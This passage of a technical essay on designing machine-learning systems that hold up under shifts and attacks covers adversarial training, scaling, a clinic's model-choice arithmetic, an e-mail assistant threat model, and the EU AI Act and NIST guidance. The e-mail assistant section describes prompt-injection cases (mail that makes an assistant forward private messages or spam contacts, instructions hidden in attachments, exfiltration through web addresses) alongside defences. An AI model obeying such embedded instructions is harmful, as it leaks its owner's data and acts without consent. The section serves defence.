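A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the core feature's clusters are centred at $\pm1$ and the spurious feature's at $\pm2$. If the spurious feature matches the label 70% of the time, its average value in the direction of the correct label is $0.7\times2-0.3\times2=0.8$. If it matches 95% of the time, the average is 1.8. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 lowers each feature's average by 0.1. That is 10% of the core feature's average, compared with 12.5% of the spurious feature's at the 70% match rate and less than 6% at the 95% rate. Retraining therefore tends to move weight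 away from the spurious feature at the 70% rate and towards it at the 95% rate. An $\ell_2$ attack changes features in proportion to the weight the model puts on them, so if the model relies mainly on the core feature, the attack does most of its damage there.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both find that training against $\ell_2$ attacks does harm, and in both the effect of training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks depends on how strong the spurious feature is compared with the core one. Moayeri and colleagues' mixed results for $\ell_\infty$ training would also make sense if their datasets fell on both sides of the point where the effect changes. Wang and colleagues add that $\ell_\infty$ training can produce a gain, not just avoid harm. However, they tested linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data, and they say that separability is hard to measure in real data,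 so a designer with real photographs can't use their results to tell which case applies. The designer can instead collect some examples in which the suspected correlation is broken and compare the ordinary and robust models on those.

### Training against one attack and meeting another

A model adversarially trained against one kind of attack may not resist others. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 8/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.7$, so a guard against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5 doesn't cover this attack. Changing a single number by 0.5 is within the $\ell_2$ limit but is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

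The gap is wider when the attacks are unrelated. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that turn a program into an image and classify it. One attack makes small changes to every pixel, and the other rewrites a few parts of the program while preserving its structure. Training against the rewriting attack gave no protection against the pixel attack, and the reverse gave no consistent protection at either of the two budgets tested. The researchers conclude that robustness is a property "of the model-threat pairing" and not of the model alone.

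Results are mixed across a wider set of image changes. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training against Gabor patterns (striped noise) improved robustness to several other families, including elastic distortions. Training against $\ell_1$ attacks helped with geometric and weather-like changes. But training against JPEG compression made models less robust to other changes, and training against wood-grain patterns made them less robust to common corruptions in particular. Adding an attack to the training mix can therefore reduce the robustness gained from training on the others.

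A designer who can list the attacks in advance can train the model on all of them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes several methods of this kind, mostly for combinations of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It also cites a proof by Croce and Hein that guarantees against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together imply one for every $\ell_p$ norm. For unlisted attacks, the methods it describes add a training penalty meant to make robustness carry over. The malware result is a reason not to count on this when the new attack works by a different mechanism.

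### Whether larger models close the gap

Larger models narrow the gap between accuracy on unaltered photographs and accuracy under attack. In the CIFAR-10 table, the larger network is 2.1 points more accurate on unaltered photographs and 4.8 points more accurate under the strongest attack. Its accuracy still falls by 46 points under that attack, compared with 49 for the smaller network.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models over several orders of magnitude in size. With $N$ parameters, the average attack success rate in per cent was about

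$$141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N .$$

A tenfold increase in size thus lowers it by about 13 points, and lowering it from 40% to 20% takes about 31 times as many parameters. The average includes random noise and existing sets of corrupted or redrawn images, which nobody selected to defeat a particular model. So the trend is better evidence about ordinary disturbances than about an opponent who searches for failures.

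Model size and data also have to grow together. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied networks with provable robustness and found that longer training on a fixed dataset soon stopped helping. More data helped, but the gains eventually diminished unless the model also grew. A later version of the paper cites a large study in which very different architectures and training methods reached similar accuracies under attack, well below what its authors believe is possible. They take this as a sign of a more basic barrier.

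The evidence is less settled for language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites work in which larger models were generally harder to attack, and other work in which attacks that fill a long prompt with examples succeeded more often on larger models. It warns against drawing conclusions from a few model sizes, because an attacker can use more computation too. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that letting a model use more computation while answering could improve results on ordinary inputs without improving them on adversarial ones, although it can help a lot if training has prepared the model to apply security rules to new inputs.

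### Between the average and the worst case

When full worst-case protection has too many drawbacks, the simplest compromise is to mix unaltered examples into the training data. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* uses unaltered images with probability $M/(M+N)$ and otherwise picks one of $N$ attack strengths at random. Raising $M$ from 1 to 2 slightly improved the smaller network's accuracy at every reported strength. It raised the larger network's accuracy on unaltered images from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under the strongest attack from 48.27% to 46.63%.

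Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, change the objective instead. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over perturbations $\delta$. For each input, they compute

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$, the formula gives the average loss over random perturbations. As $q$ grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the highest loss matters. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for 99% of perturbations and 10 for the other 1%. The formula gives 0.2 for $q=1$, 1.0 for $q=2$, 6.3 for $q=10$ and 9.5 for $q=100$. If only one perturbation in a million has a loss of 10, $q=10$ gives 2.5, while the worst case is still 10.

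The best model depends on $q$. The table shows losses on CIFAR-10, with $\mu$ uniform over changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

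Adversarial training has by far the lowest worst-case loss, but random perturbations give a lower loss than adversarial training up to $q=10$. The first and last columns alone don't show where the order changes.

The main drawback of an intermediate $q$ is the computation it requires. Random sampling rarely hits the perturbations that dominate the formula. For the ordinary model at $q=1{,}000$, its estimate was 1.216 instead of 4.991. Rice and colleagues use a sampler that moves gradually towards high-loss perturbations, but it needs so many samples that training on CIFAR-10 was difficult. They did train a model this way on handwritten digits, with $q=1{,}000$. Its average loss was lower than the adversarially trained model's (0.024 against 0.039), but its worst-case loss was about six times as high (1.646 against 0.270).

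Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require robustness to most perturbations instead of all. For a tolerated share $\rho$, each input contributes the smallest loss level that at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations exceeds:

$$\inf\big\{u:\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)>u\big]\le\rho\big\}.$$

With $\rho=0$, this is again the worst case, excluding perturbations with probability zero. In the example with 1% bad perturbations, $\rho=1\%$ gives a loss of 0.1 because the formula excludes the bad ones, however harmful they are. If their share rises to 1.1%, the loss jumps to 10. The $q$ formula has no such threshold, but the designer can never use it to disregard a rare, very high loss.

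Tolerating a few bad perturbations can remove the conflict with accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, an adversary who moves every feature by 0.06 in the harmful direction shifts their average by 0.06, which reverses its sign. If each feature instead moves by a random amount of up to 0.06 either way, the changes almost cancel, and the average typically shifts by about 0.0003, far less than its natural standard deviation of 0.01. The model that averages the weak features therefore keeps its accuracy of over 99% under nearly all perturbations in the set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) claims more generally that in high dimensions probabilistic robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy and can need no more data than ordinary training.

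The protection covers only perturbations distributed according to $\mu$. An attacker who searches can still find a perturbation on which the model is allowed to fail, and an attacker who can compute the harmful direction needs only one try.

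## Criteria for a deployed system

Few deployed systems fit only one of the six positions. An opponent may control one component, while another drifts on its own and a third hardly changes. A designer can still draw questions from the positions and ask them about each component.

### Seven questions about a component

1. Who or what sets its value? This question comes from the position that names one component. At the clinic, doctors set the test orders, and the local population determines the prevalence. If different people control different parts of a component, the designer should split it.
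2. Does anyone who can set it gain when the system fails? This is the threat-model question. If someone does, the designer needs to know how cheaply that person can find a harmful value. If nobody does, the designer needs to know how often harmful values occur.
3. How far has it moved before? This comes from the use of past shifts, and the answer can also supply the radius of a ball.
4. Would anyone notice a shift before it did harm? Abstention depends on this, since a model can refuse only the inputs it can tell apart from ordinary ones.
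5. Can anyone undo the harm? This also comes from abstention, where the designer compares the harm of a mistake with that of a refusal.
6. Can the system still do its task if the designer distrusts the component? Designers who assume as little as possible start here, and keep only the assumptions without which they get no answer.
7. What does the guard cost on ordinary inputs? Anyone who guards a whole ball has to ask this when choosing the radius.

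Designers probably overestimate their ability to notice a shift. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly. Leaving a component unguarded and catching attacks as they arrive may therefore be no easier than guarding it. A NIST workshop with more than 400 participants also found that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss hidden instructions and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

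### Where the positions conflict

Designing from past shifts and designing from the threat model lead to opposite choices when incentives change. For example, if an insurer starts paying patients for "sick" results and nobody has forged a test order before, a designer using past shifts would leave the test order unguarded, while one using the threat model would guard it from the day the payments start. The threat model is the better guide here because the old records predate the payments. If nobody gains from a failure, the records are better evidence than a designer's guess about what might go wrong.

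Guarding against every shift within a ball can also lead to the opposite choice from guarding against shifts in one named component, as it did for the routine-testing clinic. A designer who knows what determines each component can name the one that will shift and need not protect against shifts in the others. Without that knowledge, the designer may name the wrong component and leave the system unprotected against the shift that actually occurs, so the ball is safer.

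Abstention conflicts with the threat model when an attacker benefits from refusals. Vassilev and colleagues list making a system unavailable as one goal of attackers, and a model that refuses every doubtful input may help an attacker with that goal. The designer should therefore ask who benefits from the model's refusals as well as its mistakes.

A designer who assesses components one at a time can also underestimate their combined risk. Shlegeris, in *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, describes situations in which perhaps 100 problems must all be avoided, and thinks it is worth some people's time to deal with them even though each one is far-fetched. If each has an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. A guard that takes almost no effort or compute may therefore be worth having even for a component that looks safe.

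### The clinic's choice between two models

Suppose the hospital can replace its model with a second one that reads patients' symptoms and ignores the test order. The second model always errs on 22% of patients. The first errs on 16% normally and on 26% if both testing rates get worse by 10 points. If that shift has probability $p$, the first model's expected error in per cent is $16+10p$, so the second model is better when

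$$16+10p>22,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>60\%.$$

The same calculation works for any guard that makes the error independent of the shift. Let $e_1$ be the unguarded model's ordinary error, $e_1'$ its error after the shift, and $e_2$ the guarded model's error. The break-even probability is

$$p^*=\frac{e_2-e_1}{e_1'-e_1}.$$

The numerator is what the guard costs on ordinary patients, and the denominator is how much damage the shift does without it.

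| Change in test ordering | First model's error | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates 10 points worse | 26% | 60% |
| Routine testing of 90% of patients | 58% | 14% |
| Every healthy patient tested and no sick ones | 100% | 7% |

The designer should add up the possible shifts before comparing the models. With a 30% chance of the moderate shift and a 4% chance of the fully adversarial one, neither reaches its own break-even point. Together they raise the first model's expected error to

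$$16+0.3\times10+0.04\times84=22.4\%,$$

so the hospital should choose the second model.

So far, a missed patient has counted the same as a false alarm. Among 1,000 patients, the first model normally misses 40 sick people and wrongly flags 120 healthy ones. After the moderate shift it misses 80 and flags 180, and after the fully adversarial one it misses 400 and flags 600. If a missed patient is as bad as five false alarms, the first model's total harm is

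$$5\times40+120=320$$

in normal conditions, 580 after the moderate shift, and 2,600 after the fully adversarial one. The second model makes 220 errors, but its total harm depends on which errors they are. The table gives the break-even probabilities for two possibilities.

| Second model's errors | Moderate shift, equal costs | Moderate shift, missed patients count five times | Fully adversarial, equal costs | Fully adversarial, missed patients count five times |
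|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 missed, 180 false alarms | 60% | 23% | 7% | 3% |
| 100 missed, 120 false alarms | 60% | Never worth it | 7% | 13% |

If the second model misses no more patients than the first normally does, counting a miss as more harmful than a false alarm makes the second model attractive at much lower probabilities of a shift. If it misses 100, its total harm is 620, more than the first model's even after the moderate shift. The hospital therefore can't choose between them using only an overall error rate of 22%.

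### Deciding without a probability

A designer doesn't need a probability if one option is better under every shift considered. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple score that hospitals already used to spot patients who were getting worse. They found the groups of patients on which the model did worst under changed test ordering, then scored qSOFA on the same groups. The model was significantly more accurate at every group size, although the test favoured qSOFA. If qSOFA were the only alternative, a hospital that cared about accuracy could choose the model without forecasting doctors' habits, at least within the range of shifts tested. (Accuracy again counts a missed case of sepsis the same as a false alarm.)

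At the clinic, neither model is better in every case. The first model's error rises by one point each time both testing rates worsen by one point, so the designer only has to judge whether the rates will worsen by more than six points on average at future clinics.

A deployment history is often too short to show which model is better. Suppose three of 20 past clinics tested routinely. That is 15%, just above the 14% break-even point, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 38%. Choosing the second model would add about five errors per 100 patients if the true share were 3%, while choosing the first would add about ten if it were 38%. Because wrongly choosing the first model could add more errors, a cautious designer has some reason to choose the second.

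Two standard rules don't require probabilities, and they give different answers for the moderate shift. The min-max rule picks the second model because its worst-case error rate is 22%, compared with 26% for the first. *Minimax regret* compares each model with whichever would have been better in hindsight, and picks the one with the smaller maximum gap. If the hospital chooses the first model and the shift happens, there are four more errors per 100 patients than necessary. If it chooses the second and nothing changes, there are six more. Minimax regret therefore picks the first model. With two models and one possible shift, this rule is equivalent to assuming that the shift has a 50% probability. For routine or fully adversarial testing, both rules pick the second model.

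The hospital could also keep both models, start with the first and switch if doctors' habits change. This works only if someone notices the change, and the overall share of patients tested is a poor signal. It is 48% at the original clinic and 50% after the moderate shift, while chance typically moves it by about 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. Confirmed diagnoses are a much better signal, since the hospital would expect 16 errors per 100 patients before the shift and 26 after it, give or take about four. The delay would cause about four extra errors, and the first model avoids about that many for every 67 patients seen before the shift. But the hospital must learn the diagnoses of the people it sent home, and having fewer errors overall does little for a patient whose missed disease is no longer treatable.

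### An e-mail assistant

Suppose an assistant built on a language model reads its owner's mailbox, drafts and sends replies, and books appointments. Its input has five components.

| Component | Who sets it | Does anyone gain from a failure? | Would the owner notice in time? | Can the assistant work if it distrusts this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's instructions | The owner | Not the owner | Usually | No |
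| Message bodies | Anyone who has the address | Some senders | Often not | Yes, for most tasks |
| Attachments | Senders, or whoever wrote the file | Some of them | Often not | Yes, for most tasks |
| Web pages | Anyone who publishes one | Some publishers | Often not | Usually |
| Dates | The mail server's clock, and senders | Occasionally | Sometimes only after a missed deadline | Yes for senders' dates, no for the clock |

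The assistant has to trust the *owner's instructions*, because without them it has no task. The designer can still limit the damage if someone steals the owner's password or the owner asks for something rash. In October 2026 NIST published ten design tenets for agents, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. They include keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and involving people when the stakes rise. For the assistant, that could mean having access to one mailbox for one day and asking for confirmation before it deletes anything permanently. The assistant should trust text that the owner pastes from elsewhere only as much as it trusts the text's source.

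Two aspects of *message bodies* need different treatment. Their topics, languages and lengths change without anyone intending harm, so the designer can test the assistant on recent mail and aim for good average performance. Any instructions in them that the assistant might follow need worst-case treatment. Vassilev and colleagues describe one message that makes an assistant forward private mail to an attacker, and another that makes it send similar messages to everyone in the owner's contacts. The absence of successful attacks so far offers little reassurance, because an attacker can send another message with almost no effort and the owner can't recall mail that has already gone out.

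The clinic's break-even calculation applies here too. Suppose a guard causes 10 extra failures in every 100 tasks, each taking five minutes of the owner's time, and a leaked mailbox would take 500 hours. That averages half a minute per task for the guard, compared with 30,000 minutes for a leak. If the guard stops every leak, it saves time overall when attacks would otherwise succeed more than once in 60,000 tasks, or about once in three years at 50 tasks a day. An owner whose address is public should probably accept the guard. With the guard, the assistant may use a message's contents in a draft, but a message can't start an action or add a recipient, and the owner approves any reply to an unfamiliar address.

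*Attachments* should get at least the same treatment, and the assistant should never run one as a program. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can hide instructions in parts of a document that a reader doesn't see, so having the owner glance at a file and approve it gives little protection. A quarantined model can read the file, but the assistant may still have to act on a value in it that could be false, such as the bank account number on an invoice. The assistant should compare that number with one the owner has already stored, and check with the owner if the two differ.

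*Web pages* are the easiest component to give up, since the assistant can answer most mail without them. They are also dangerous, because an instruction in a message can send the assistant to a page that contains further instructions, and a request for a page can carry private data out in the page's address. The designer should switch browsing off by default. If a task needs it, the assistant can visit sites from a list that the owner has approved, using addresses that contain nothing from the mailbox.

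*Dates* mostly need protection from ordinary change. The assistant is certain to be working later than its training data, so the designer should supply the current date from a trusted clock. Senders can write anything in their own date fields, but the assistant can order messages by the arrival times that the owner's mail server records. Honest dates can also mislead, because "04/05" means 4 May to some people and 5 April to others. Asking the owner about an ambiguous date takes seconds, so the assistant should abstain until the owner answers. Someone may gain by falsifying a date that determines when money is due, so the assistant should treat such a date like the bank account on the invoice.

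### What official texts require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It treats ordinary failures and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, security measures must address tampered training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

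Article 15 singles out the shift that occurs when a system keeps learning in use and its biased outputs influence its later inputs. The developer must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. It could arise at the clinic if doctors ordered tests for the patients the model had labelled "sick", and the model then retrained on those orders.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the Council's final vote published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Commission says the delay will help ensure that technical standards are ready in time. A diagnostic model regulated as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028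 date, though the amendment also allows the EU to limit the Act's application where the law on medical devices already has similar requirements. An ordinary e-mail assistant is probably not high-risk, but one that screened job applications could be, since the Commission lists employment among the areas covered.

Either of the clinic's models could arguably satisfy Article 15, the first because it is more accurate in normal conditions and the second because it performs more consistently. The article sets no maximum error, no size of shift that a system must withstand, and no probability above which a system must guard against a shift. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually narrow the choice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings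 in these provisions.

NIST's voluntary guide classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps a designer work out who can set a component and who gains from a failure. The guide does not cover inaccuracy without an attacker, so it does not help with the routine-testing clinic, but it is more useful for the e-mail assistant. Because no existing defence fully prevents hidden instructions from working, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible. They mention using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

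The guide also cites a result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before deployment, because it can make attacks take more resources than many attackers are willing to spend.

Vassilev and colleagues say the trade-off between accuracy and robustness usually has no mathematically best answer. They recommend ruling out any option that a designer could improve in one respect without worsening it in another. This rule would exclude a third model for the clinic with error rates of 18% normally and 26% after the moderate shift, because the first model has a lower error rate normally and the same rate after the shift. It would not help choose between the first and second models. The guide makes no recommendation about how much risk to accept and "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations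 should decide whether to use a system. A draft of the next edition, which NIST (2026) opened for comment until 18 December 2026, focuses on attacks on agents.

Article 15 requires developers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't expressly require them to state its accuracy after a shift. The clinic's developer might therefore report the 16% error without mentioning the 26%. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest a "warning label" that describes the kinds of patients on whom a model does badly. For the first model, the label could say that its error rises to 58% at a clinic that tests nearly everyone.
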